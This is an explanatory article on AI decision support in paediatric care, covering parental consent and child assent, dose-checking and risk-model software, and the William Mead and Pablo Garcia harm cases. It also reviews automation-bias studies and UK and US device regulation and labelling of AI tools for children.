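# AI decision support in children's medicine and therapy: consent, accountability and human oversight

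## Who decides for a child, and what decision software does

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician, patient or parent information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. In children's medicine, hospitals and clinics use it to check drug doses, read scans, estimate the risk of infection and plan treatment. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, but a growing share is artificial intelligence (AI) in today's usual sense, meaning models trained on data. Many of the legal and ethical questions are the same as in adult medicine, but a child usually cannot authorise their own treatment, and developers built most of the software with adults in mind.

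### Child, parents and clinician

An adult who understands a proposed treatment can accept or refuse it, and the doctor needs nobody else's agreement. A child's treatment involves three parties. Parents hold most of the legal authority, the clinician brings medical judgement and owes a duty to the child rather than to the parents, and the child has a claim to be heard that grows with age. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for US children's doctors, based its consent policy on this growing claim. *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), the technical report behind the policy by Aviva Katz and Sally Webb, describes a process that includes more of the child's opinion as the child matures. The Academy's newer guidance on critically ill children (2026) still treats agreement through shared decision-making as the ideal.

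In the Academy's vocabulary, only patients can give informed consent, because consent is a decision about one's own body. Cummings and Mercurio, in *Autonomy, Beneficence, and the Rights of Parents and Children*, a teaching guide for trainee doctors, explain that parents instead give *parental permission*, which legally authorises treatment for their child. The usual reasons for trusting parents with this power are that they are responsible for the child's upbringing, will live with the consequences, know the child best, and love the child enough to choose well. The power has limits. A competent adult may refuse lifesaving chemotherapy for herself, but if parents insist on herbal medicine alone for a child with a highly treatable cancer, the hospital may ask a court to order the treatment.

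*Assent* is the child's own agreement. Clinicians seek it according to the child's age and understanding, and it usually lacks the legal force of consent. The clinician helps the child understand the condition, describes what the tests and treatment will be like, checks what the child has understood, and then asks whether the child is willing. Assent is hardest to handle when the child says no. In one of Cummings and Mercurio's teaching cases, an eight-year-old refuses medicine for his behaviour while both parents demand it. In *Adolescent Decision-Making in Health Care*, the bioethics lawyer Reckess summarises the Academy's 2016 guidance as advising that doctors should respect a child's refusal when the matter is neither urgent nor life-threatening.

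Parents and doctors are both supposed to decide by the *best-interests standard*, which means weighing a treatment's benefits and burdens for the patient. This weighing is often subjective, and Cummings and Mercurio would generally let the family's values settle it. They would overrule parents only when the parents' choice is clearly against the child's interests and has major consequences, not just because the doctor thinks another option is better.

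The same standard appears in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, a weaker phrase than the "paramount consideration" that Article 21 reserves for adoption. Article 12 gives every child capable of forming views the right to express them, and requires states to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so its influence there is more moral than legal.

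English law goes beyond assent by allowing a child under 16 to consent alone to a treatment they understand well enough. This is called *Gillick competence*, after a 1985 House of Lords case. Lord Scarman wrote in that case that "the parental right yields to the child's right" once the child has sufficient understanding and intelligence (quoted in the MDU's *Gillick competence*). Under *Making decisions*, the General Medical Council's guidance for British doctors, the young person must be able to understand, retain, use and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Competence depends on the decision, so a thirteen-year-old may be competent to accept a plaster cast but not a risky operation.

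The law presumes capacity from the age of 16. If a younger child is not competent to consent, consent from one person with parental responsibility, who may be a guardian or a local authority, is enough, according to the NHS's *Children and young people*. Parents cannot overturn a competent child's consent to treatment that the doctor considers in the child's best interests, but the High Court can override a competent child's refusal.

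The nearest American idea is the *mature-minor doctrine*, under which a minor with something like adult judgement may consent to or refuse general medical care. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised it in 1989 for cases where clear and convincing evidence shows that the minor appreciates the consequences. Reckess counts 17 states with such a rule in statute or case law, based on a 2013 survey. Three of the statutes apply only when a parent is unavailable or unwilling. New York has no such rule. In 1991, a court there ordered a fifteen-year-old with tumours in his chest to undergo diagnostic surgery he had refused, without holding a hearing at which he could explain his refusal. Even where the doctrine exists, most providers rarely apply it, according to SchoolHouse Connection's *Minor Medical Consent Laws by State* (2025). Many states do let minors consent alone to particular kinds of care,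 such as treatment for addiction or sexually transmitted infections.

### From a dose warning to a machine that acts

Alongside these three parties, software is a source of advice with no legal standing of its own. Its effect on the decision depends on what it produces and who judges the result before it reaches the child. Suppose parents bring a seven-week-old boy, weighing 5 kilograms, to an emergency department with a fever.

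The simplest decision software checks doses. When a doctor orders a drug with a maximum dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram for a boy who weighs 5 kilograms, the program calculates a limit of 75 milligrams and shows a warning if the order is higher. Anyone can verify that calculation on paper. But the check depends on the weight being entered correctly. If a nurse enters the boy's weight in pounds, as 11 instead of 5, the limit rises to 165 milligrams, and an order for 150 milligrams, twice the safe dose, goes through without a warning.

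A risk model turns many measurements into a probability, in this case the chance that a serious bacterial infection is causing the fever. *Transforming Pediatric Care Through AI* (Mbogori-Kairichi, 2026) describes one for feverish infants with a sensitivity of 98.6% (the share of infected babies it flags) and a specificity of 74.9% (the share of uninfected babies it clears). If 100 of every 1,000 feverish babies had such an infection, the model would flag about 99 of them and miss one or two. It would also flag about 226 babies without one. Fewer than a third of the flagged babies would be infected, so a flag on this boy is much weaker evidence than the sensitivity suggests. A score like this is most useful for deciding which babies can skip a lumbar puncture, in which a needle is put into the lower back to test for meningitis. By one estimate, the model could avoid 68.5% of unnecessary lumbar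 punctures.

Other systems recommend a treatment, including the specific antibiotic and dose. The doctor still signs the order but starts from a finished plan, which creates a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Software can also act without approval at each step. A program that adjusted the rate of the boy's infusion pump as his readings changed would be an *autonomous system*, one whose result takes effect without a clinician interpreting it first. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health* places image-reading aids and structured risk models closest to cautious use, and concludes that autonomous diagnosis and treatment recommendation still need substantially stronger evidence from children.

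*Human oversight* is the power and duty of a person to understand, question, override or stop a system's output. It takes different work in each case. A pharmacist can redo the multiplication in seconds. A doctor has to know how the model performs in babies of this age to question its risk score. A nurse needs an alarm and enough time to stop the pump.

How the software was built also matters. *Rule-based software* follows rules that people wrote, and an inspector can read them all. A trained model contains a pattern that a computer extracted from past patients' data. Mbogori-Kairichi describes a sepsis model that developers trained on heart-rate variability, breathing and oxygen saturation in high-risk newborns. Nobody wrote the resulting pattern down as instructions. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also trained models, but they work mainly from text and produce text.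 A doctor or parent can ask one almost any question about the boy, including questions on which nobody has tested it, and rewording the question may change the answer.

The line between rules and models is not sharp, because some rules that doctors can apply by hand are derived from data. PECARN, a network of children's emergency departments in the United States and Canada, used statistics on children's injuries to derive one such rule, for deciding which head injuries need no CT scan. In a validation study that included 19,999 children with minor head trauma, the rule's sensitivity for clinically important brain injury was 100% in children under two and 98.8% in older children.

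### Why results from adults may not carry over

PECARN's researchers developed and tested their rule on children. An error rate measured in adults may not hold for children, who also differ greatly from one another. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* contrasts premature newborns, whose organs are immature, with adolescents past puberty, who have adult physiology. Normal ranges therefore change with age, and a resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is ordinary in a newborn but alarming in a fifteen-year-old.

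Drug treatment has the same difficulty. Doses for children depend on weight, age and maturation, and the margin between too little and too much is narrow and changes quickly. According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a large share of children's prescribing is also *off-label*, meaning outside the uses the regulator authorised, with doses extrapolated from adult literature. Medication errors are about as common in children as in adults, but their potential for harm is substantially greater in children.

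*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports the most direct measurement of the problem, an experiment with chest X-rays. Researchers trained models on four adult datasets to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, then ran them on images of healthy adults and healthy children, so every detection was a false alarm. Age made no consistent difference among the adults, but among children under 11, false alarms became more frequent as age fell (a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line), whichever adult dataset the researchers had used. Adjusting the images for contrast and quality did not fix this.

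The likely reason is that an infant's heart normally looks large relative to the chest. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review of published tests, found that the models performed worse in children overall, with the largest drop below the age of two. Fracture detectors often flagged the normal wedge shape of a growing vertebra as a break. Both works concern images, so neither measures how much accuracy models that use laboratory values or clinical notes lose in children.

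Training on children's data instead is difficult because there is little of it. Many childhood diseases are rare, and *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* points out that dividing even a large group of patients from several hospitals by age, weight and disease leaves only small subgroups. Sezgin and Boch (2026), in *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, cite a figure of less than 1% for children's share of public medical imaging data.

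Small numbers also make good results hard to trust. In one study that Mbogori-Kairichi describes, researchers tried to predict bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a chronic lung disease of premature babies, in 61 infants, of whom 26 developed it. When they added an AI analysis of physiological signals to the clinical data, sensitivity rose from 74% to 88%. With only 26 affected babies, that means about four more were correctly identified.

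A hospital often cannot tell from the label whether an AI device is suitable for children. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites an analysis of 876 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which only 17% had explicit labelling for children.

### Who answers for harm

If the feverish boy received a harmful dose, several parties might be held responsible. A court would judge the clinician who signed the order by the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. The hospital, as the *deployer* (the organization that put the system to use), chose the software, configured the warnings and trained the staff. The developer designed the product and decided which patients to test it on. A regulator may have allowed it onto the market, though courts seldom make regulators pay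 damages. Parents might also be held responsible if they gave the wrong weight or operated a device at home.

How to divide responsibility among developers, institutions and clinicians is still unsettled, and *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* lists it among the questions that accountability rules have yet to clarify. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* observes that an infant cannot recognise, question or refuse a wrong recommendation. An adult patient may notice that today's tablet looks different from yesterday's, but an infant depends on other people for all checking.

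Existing guidance settles little of this. Richter, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Toward governance of artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, reviewed frameworks for medical AI and identified four gaps in their coverage of children: too little stakeholder involvement, a lack of consent and assent procedures suited to a child's development, limited efforts to reduce bias, and unclear accountability. They also found that radiology dominates the FDA-cleared software for children.

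Sezgin and Boch describe a patchwork of privacy statutes, device regulation that covers only some software, and non-binding advice from professional and international bodies. They say it lacks a framework specific to children that turns principles into criteria a hospital can apply. They propose one called PAIR (Pediatric AI Implementation Readiness), a checklist covering seven domains that range from ethics and data to cost and reporting. A hospital using it would look for accuracy figures by age group, a log of the software's outputs and clinicians' responses, a clear way to override the software, and criteria for retiring it.

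The checklist is voluntary and has no numerical pass mark, and Sezgin and Boch report no trial of it in a hospital. Getting hospitals and researchers to use such guidance may be harder than writing it. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* reports that ACCEPT-AI, an earlier set of recommendations for AI research involving children, has had limited adoption.

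Any software used in a child's care raises four practical questions. Who consents, and do the parents and the child know enough about the software to do so? Who has to check its output, and can that person overrule it in time? Who is accountable if the child is harmed? Which device and data rules apply? On this last question, Sezgin and Boch estimate that most AI tools in paediatric care may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction or under some other kind of regulation.

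## Two children harmed when software and staff both failed

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014, the day after his mother rang NHS 111, England's telephone helpline for urgent medical problems. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), swallowed 39 antibiotic pills in July 2013 when he should have had one. The software in both cases was rule-based and did not use a trained model. The cases still matter for AI because detailed accounts exist of who did what, and because the main protection against a software error was a person who was supposed to notice it. Hospitals that use trained models mostly rely on people in the same way.

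### William Mead and the 111 call

The call handlers who answer 111 calls, who are not doctors or nurses, read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways. The questions start with signs of immediate danger and work down to milder symptoms. Each answer determines the next question, and the sequence ends in a *disposition*, meaning the kind of help the patient needs and how soon. According to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, the program does not diagnose and assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call.

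William had already been unwell for six to eight weeks. Family doctors (GPs) at his local practice had seen him six times without recognising the chest infection and pneumonia that led to sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. BBC News' *The wider lessons of William's death* explains that nobody took his heart rate at a visit two days before he died, when it was very probably raised.

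His mother, Melissa Mead, called 111 the next day, a Saturday. The Independent's *Melissa Mead baby William's fate was sealed* quotes a BBC interview in which she said the service classed William's condition as non-urgent and promised a call back within six hours. An out-of-hours GP, who could not see William's medical records, rang three hours later and advised her to let him sleep. She found him dead just after eight the next morning.

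After an inquest in June 2015 identified missed opportunities, NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, led an investigation with the local commissioning body. Their root cause analysis, published in January 2016, found that NHS Pathways was not sensitive enough to the warning signs of sepsis. The program's structured questions did not easily pick up subtle changes in a deteriorating child, according to the summary in Healthcare Leader, and William did not have all the classic signs. Pulse's *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reports that the program missed a sudden drop in temperature. A child whose high fever has given way to a low temperature may be getting worse, but a question about fever alone would produce a reassuring answer.

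Staff also made mistakes. The call handler did not probe enough and should have treated the call as complex and asked a clinician for help. The GP's notes were incomplete, and the advice to the parents about what to do if William got worse was vague. The investigators also thought a doctor or nurse on the line would probably have recognised William's "cries as a child in distress" (their report, quoted in BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*). The program had no question that would have captured the sound of his cries.

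The handler's mistake is hard to separate from the design of the service. In the House of Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *William Mead* (2016), Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, said the service trained its call handlers not to deviate from their script. The opposition's health spokesperson said some had as little as six weeks' training. So the service expected handlers to notice when the script was failing, but gave them neither the clinical knowledge to do so nor much freedom to act on their doubts.

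The report held no individual responsible. It concluded that William would probably have survived if any of several people had acted differently, but that their omissions were not "direct serious failings". It excused the call handler because they lacked clinical training. Hunt apologised to the family on behalf of the government and the NHS. Responsibility therefore rested with institutions, including the ambulance trust that ran the 111 service and the company Serco. RCNi's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis calls for NHS 111* names Serco as the operator of the out-of-hours service.

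### What changed, and what later deaths revealed

In response to the recommendations, NHS England (2016) delayed that spring's release of NHS Pathways to add a question about whether a severely ill child under five had cold hands or feet. For babies under one who were cool or clammy, the least urgent advice the program could give became to go to an emergency department within an hour. For children between one and five who seemed confused, the minimum became urgent primary care within two hours. William had already turned one, so the stricter rule would not have applied to him.

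NHS England also made it easier for handlers to pass complex calls to a clinician, and told them to check that the caller accepted the outcome as reasonable. The second change gives parents a role in checking the software. Melissa Mead had seen the whole illness, unlike the handler and the out-of-hours doctor.

Because people wrote the rules, they could find the missing question and add it, but each edit covered only the patients its writers had in mind. Sebastian Hibberd, aged six, died after calls to the same service, and his inquest found that the program still had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five. A question about green vomit, a possible sign of a blocked bowel, came up only if the child had been in severe pain for more than four hours, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths Sebastian Hibberd* (2019). HSJ's *Young children among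 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 reports since 2015 in which coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths, raised safety concerns about NHS Pathways.

Replying to a coroner about another child, Robert Hogg, the program's managers denied that the software was at fault and asked for the allegation to be struck from the record (NHS Pathways, 2015). They cited twelve incidents involving childhood sepsis in more than 12 million calls and attributed most of them to operational problems outside the program's assessment. That rate is very low, but the 12 million include callers of every age with every kind of complaint. It doesn't show how well the program detects sepsis, which depends on what share of the children with sepsis it sent for urgent care. The count of twelve also includes only incidents that somebody recognised and reported.

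The most recent dispute concerns Theo Tuikubulau, a three-year-old who died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother had told call handlers that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. MPDS, the triage program used on Devon's 999 emergency line, put him in ambulance category 1, the most urgent. NHS Pathways, used on the 111 line, put him in category 2. Wiltshire (2026), in *Theo Tuikubulau*, the coroner's report on the case, warned that this difference amounted to a two-tier system and asked NHS England to act.

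NHS England had already acknowledged that NHS Pathways did not ask about blue skin or lips. But in its March reply, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), it decided against changing either program. It argued that sending the fastest ambulances to every patient with any blueness could delay help for the sickest, and that both programs would put a child like Theo in category 1. The coroner asked how that could be true, since the inquest had heard that both programs triaged him correctly but reached different answers.

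The second reply, NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), says that the result depends on how the handler records the child's consciousness. A child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness should count as unconscious, and test calls made on that basis produced category 1. If the handler records the child as conscious but fighting for breath, further questions decide between categories 1 and 2. NHS England promised new advice that handlers who are unsure about a small child's consciousness must have immediate support from a supervisor or clinician. It did not explain in the letter why the inquest had been told that the original triage was correct. Eleven years after William's death, the remedy again relied on handlers without clinical training to recognise an ambiguous case and ask for help.

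### A low-risk device under UK rules

NHS Pathways is a Class I medical device, the lowest of the UK's risk classes, which NHS's *Determining if a technology is a medical device* describes as generally low risk. The maker of a Class I software device normally declares that it meets the rules, without an outside body assessing it first. NHS England makes NHS Pathways and also responds to coroners who criticise it. The instructions tell clinicians not to rely solely on the program's output, but most of the staff who use it on 111 calls are not clinicians.

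Trained models can fall into the same class. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a testing scheme run by the UK device regulator, the MHRA, describes TORTUS, a language-model product that transcribes consultations and extracts clinical information from them. TORTUS was also a self-declared Class I device.

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would update the classification rules. Most stand-alone medical software would stay in Class I in Great Britain, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), whereas current EU rules generally put it in the higher Class IIa. The European Commission has also proposed moving some of it to Class I. The draft would also let developers change their software without full recertification if the changes followed a plan agreed in advance. The law firm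 expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, subject to Parliament's approval.

A separate commission set up by the MHRA has looked at AI in particular. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the present framework was sufficient. The MHRA published the commission's recommendations in September as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, they include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients. The government is to respond separately. Continuous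 monitoring would address the gap in the Hogg reply, provided that somebody follows up the children sent home on the software's assessment as well as those it flags.

### Pablo Garcia and the 39 pills

NHS Pathways lacked a question, whereas the software in San Francisco produced warnings that staff dismissed. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the San Francisco case in *The Overdose* (2015), a series of articles drawn from a book on computers in medicine.

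Garcia had a rare immune disorder and took the antibiotic Septra to prevent infections. He weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital required doctors to prescribe by weight for anyone under 40 kilograms. The young doctor who admitted him ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which comes to 193 milligrams. The nearest tablet contained 160 milligrams, and one tablet was the right dose.

A safety policy then made the error possible. Because 160 milligrams differed from 193 by more than 5%, the pharmacist could not approve the rounding and asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams. The doctor reopened the order and typed 160, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram. The computer therefore multiplied 160 by 38.6 and produced an order for about 6,200 milligrams, more than 38 times the intended dose. Wachter says the process "never could have happened in the age of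 paper", in a passage quoted by Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read*.

The computer showed the doctor an overdose warning, and the doctor clicked past it. The order went back to the same pharmacist, who had just worked out the correct dose and believed the order matched it. The pharmacist also saw a warning and dismissed it. Wachter points out that the warning for a 39-fold overdose looked much like the warning for a trivial excess. The hospital had chosen not to set maximum doses that the system would refuse to exceed, partly because some of its patients had rare diseases or were on research protocols that called for unusual doses.

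The approved order then went to a dispensing robot, which collected and packaged the pills as instructed. A pharmacy worker counting out 39 tablets for one dose might have stopped to ask why. Using a robot for this work removed that unplanned safety check.

Brooke Levitt, the nurse, thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt then scanned the barcode on the first pill. The scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills, and Levitt wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, as GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts. But the scanner only compared the pills with the order, so it could catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a mistake in the order itself. Garcia took the pills. Just past midnight he complained of numbness and tingling all over. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

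On paper, the system had five checks (the doctor, the pharmacist, the robot, the nurse and the scanner), but they were not independent. The robot and the scanner treated the order as correct, and each person had reason to think that an earlier step had confirmed it. If five independent checks each missed one error in ten, only one error in 100,000 would get through all of them. When each check relies on the one before, the figure can be close to one in ten.

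The ignored warnings are an example of *alert fatigue*, in which staff see so many warnings, most of them unimportant, that they stop reading them. Wachter reports that UCSF's pharmacists were getting pop-up alerts on nearly half of roughly 350,000 medication orders a month. Nobody can investigate that many, so pharmacists have to dismiss them quickly to get their work done. Prediction models add more false alarms.

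### Does checking work better with AI?

It may well be harder, because rechecking a diagnosis takes far longer than rechecking a dose, and a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, with plausible reasons.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from the language model GPT-4o available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, so the training had not protected them from the bad advice. However, a hospital would not tolerate advice that was wrong anywhere near half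 the time. And because both groups had AI, the trial did not test whether doctors do better with it than without it.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. They were more accurate overall with the AI, but in 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct first judgement to follow incorrect AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors larger.

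A person who relies on software may also become worse at the task the software does. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, and it does not show whether the skill comes back.

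None of the three studies covered the care of children. The effects could be larger there, because serious illness is rarer in children and most clinicians get less practice at recognising it, but this is an untested guess.

Clinicians make mistakes without software too. GPs saw William Mead six times, with no script to follow, and missed the infection. A program that required a heart rate reading at the last visit might have saved him. It is fairer to compare all the errors made with software to all those made without it, and the pathologists made fewer with it. But the question missing from NHS Pathways affected every 111 call in England until somebody corrected it, many more patients than one doctor's blind spot would affect.

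The details of the software's design do more to help people catch its errors than telling them to be careful. Some of the best changes remove the need for vigilance. A system that blocked any order above an absolute maximum, unless a second person gave a reason, would have stopped Garcia's overdose at the first screen. Displaying "39 tablets" next to the usual "1 tablet" would have made the error obvious even to someone who never looked at the units. Cutting trivial warnings makes the serious ones easier to notice.

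With trained models, clinicians could record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, as the pathologists did. They might still change a correct judgement to a wrong one, but the hospital could see the disagreement and send the case to a second reader. Regular work without the software might help preserve skill, though the Polish study did not test that.

There is weaker evidence that explaining a model's advice helps clinicians catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of adults with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below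 the baseline, which was not a significant improvement over the biased advice alone.

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that does little for someone in Levitt's position, who doubts an order while the supervisor is busy and the scanner confirms it. It would have helped to have a pharmacist to call who had not already approved the dose, and a clear rule that the pills stay wrapped until that pharmacist answers.

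## US device rules and the missing age labels

NHS Pathways is a medical device in Britain, but much of the decision software in American hospitals is not legally a device, and the FDA never reviews it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 to remove some decision software from the legal definition of a device. The exemption covers only software for clinicians, so a program that advises patients or parents remains a device.

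### Four criteria for exemption

A program escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
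3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Under the guidance, a single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a cut-off.

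Under the third criterion, a health care professional is someone with a licence, registration or certification. A program like NHS Pathways would therefore fail this criterion if its users were unlicensed call handlers. Dose warnings like the ones Pablo Garcia's doctor and pharmacist dismissed would probably be exempt, because the FDA's examples of exempt software include notifications that prevent medication errors.

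Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device. The FDA argues that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, but pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues did not follow bad advice more often under time pressure.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA softened this position on 6 January 2026 and issued a version with minor corrections on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation still formally fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

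In one example, the FDA tolerates a program that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency would regulate the program if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Similarly, it tolerates a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but would regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

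The legal term for this tolerance is *enforcement discretion*. The software remains a device in law, and because the guidance is not binding, the FDA could withdraw its tolerance without an act of Congress. In practice the developer judges first whether only one option is appropriate, since it doesn't have to submit the software to the FDA before selling it. That judgement is easy for a common infection with a clear guideline, but much harder for a premature baby who needs a drug with no authorised dose for newborns. Specialists may disagree about the dose, and a doctor who sees one answer on the screen may not realise there is any disagreement.

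Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and think it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. The four criteria have not changed, because they are set by statute. But the FDA's tolerance of single answers could matter a good deal for language models, which tend to produce one answer where older software produced a list.

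### The same tool for a paediatrician and a parent

Suppose a four-year-old girl who weighs 16 kilograms has an ear infection. A program takes her age, weight, allergies and latest kidney test, applies a guideline dose of 90 milligrams of an antibiotic per kilogram a day, split into two doses, and recommends 720 milligrams twice a day. The developer sells one version to paediatricians and another, with identical code, as an app for parents.

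| Criterion | Paediatrician's version | Parent's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: her weight and one kidney test are single measurements | Met, for the same reason |
| 2. Medical information | Met: the program uses ordinary facts about the patient and a published guideline | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met if the program lists options. If it gives one dose, the FDA tolerates this only where no other option is clinically appropriate | Not met: a parent is not a health care professional |
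| 4. Independent review | Met if the doctor can see the inputs, the guideline and the calculation, and has time to check them | Not met: the reviewer has to be a professional |

The parent's version is a device, and explaining the arithmetic more clearly would not change that. The FDA's closest published example is a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. It fails the third criterion because it is not for professionals, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The paediatrician's version would lose its exemption if the developer added a feature that examined a photograph of the girl's eardrum, because it would then fail the first criterion.

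Some software that counts as a device can be sold without FDA review. Under older policies, the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software, including software for patients and caregivers. A dosing app is unlikely to qualify, because a wrong dose can do serious harm.

Treating the two versions differently makes sense because a paediatrician is more likely than a parent to notice a tenfold error. The rule matters more in children's medicine than in most adult medicine because parents give so much of the care at home. However, under the exemption nobody outside the company checks the paediatrician's version before it is sold, and Garcia's overdose got past a doctor and a pharmacist who both knew the right dose.

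### Three routes to market

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell many devices in the lowest class and some in the middle one without prior review. The rest have three main routes to market. In a *510(k)* submission, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. *De Novo* classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. *Premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices and requires clinical testing and a full review of safety and effectiveness.

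Almost all AI devices take the first route, 510(k). *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers the 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of November 2024. Of these, 925 came through 510(k), 23 through De Novo and four through premarket approval. The median review took 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval.

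They think the older device in the comparison often had no AI. A hospital can learn little about how a trained model performs in a three-year-old from its equivalence to an older product, especially if that product was for adults.

### How many AI devices have a label for children

A device's *indications for use* are the part of its authorisation that states which condition and which patients it is for. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the general labelling regulations for devices, unlike those for drugs, do not require an age range there. The FDA's advice is more demanding for software that is exempt from device rules. It recommends that the labelling identify the intended patients and describe any groups in whom the algorithm is untested, although nobody checks this before sale.

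Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 (60%) of the 948 AI devices with an indications statement did not specify an age. Only 42 had labels that specifically included patients aged 17 or younger, and 35 of those also included adults. The other seven were exclusively for children, but two were modifications of existing products, leaving five distinct technologies. The first AI device specifically labeled for children dates from 2015, and the first exclusively for children dates from 2020. Ten of the 18 clinical areas, including ophthalmology and gastroenterology, had no device specifically labeled for children.

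For medical devices, the FDA defines a paediatric patient as anyone under 22. This definition raises the number of paediatric AI devices to 116, but 74 of them are for patients aged 18 and over.

Brewster and colleagues, in *JAMA Pediatrics*, counted 149 devices with labelling for children, which is the source of the much higher figure of 17% given earlier. The difference probably comes from how each team treated vague labels. Zapotoczny and colleagues grouped 102 devices separately because their labels referred to patients of all ages, or to both adults and children, without giving ages in numbers. Adding these to the 42 makes 144 devices, or 15%. Different dates and age limits could explain the remaining gap.

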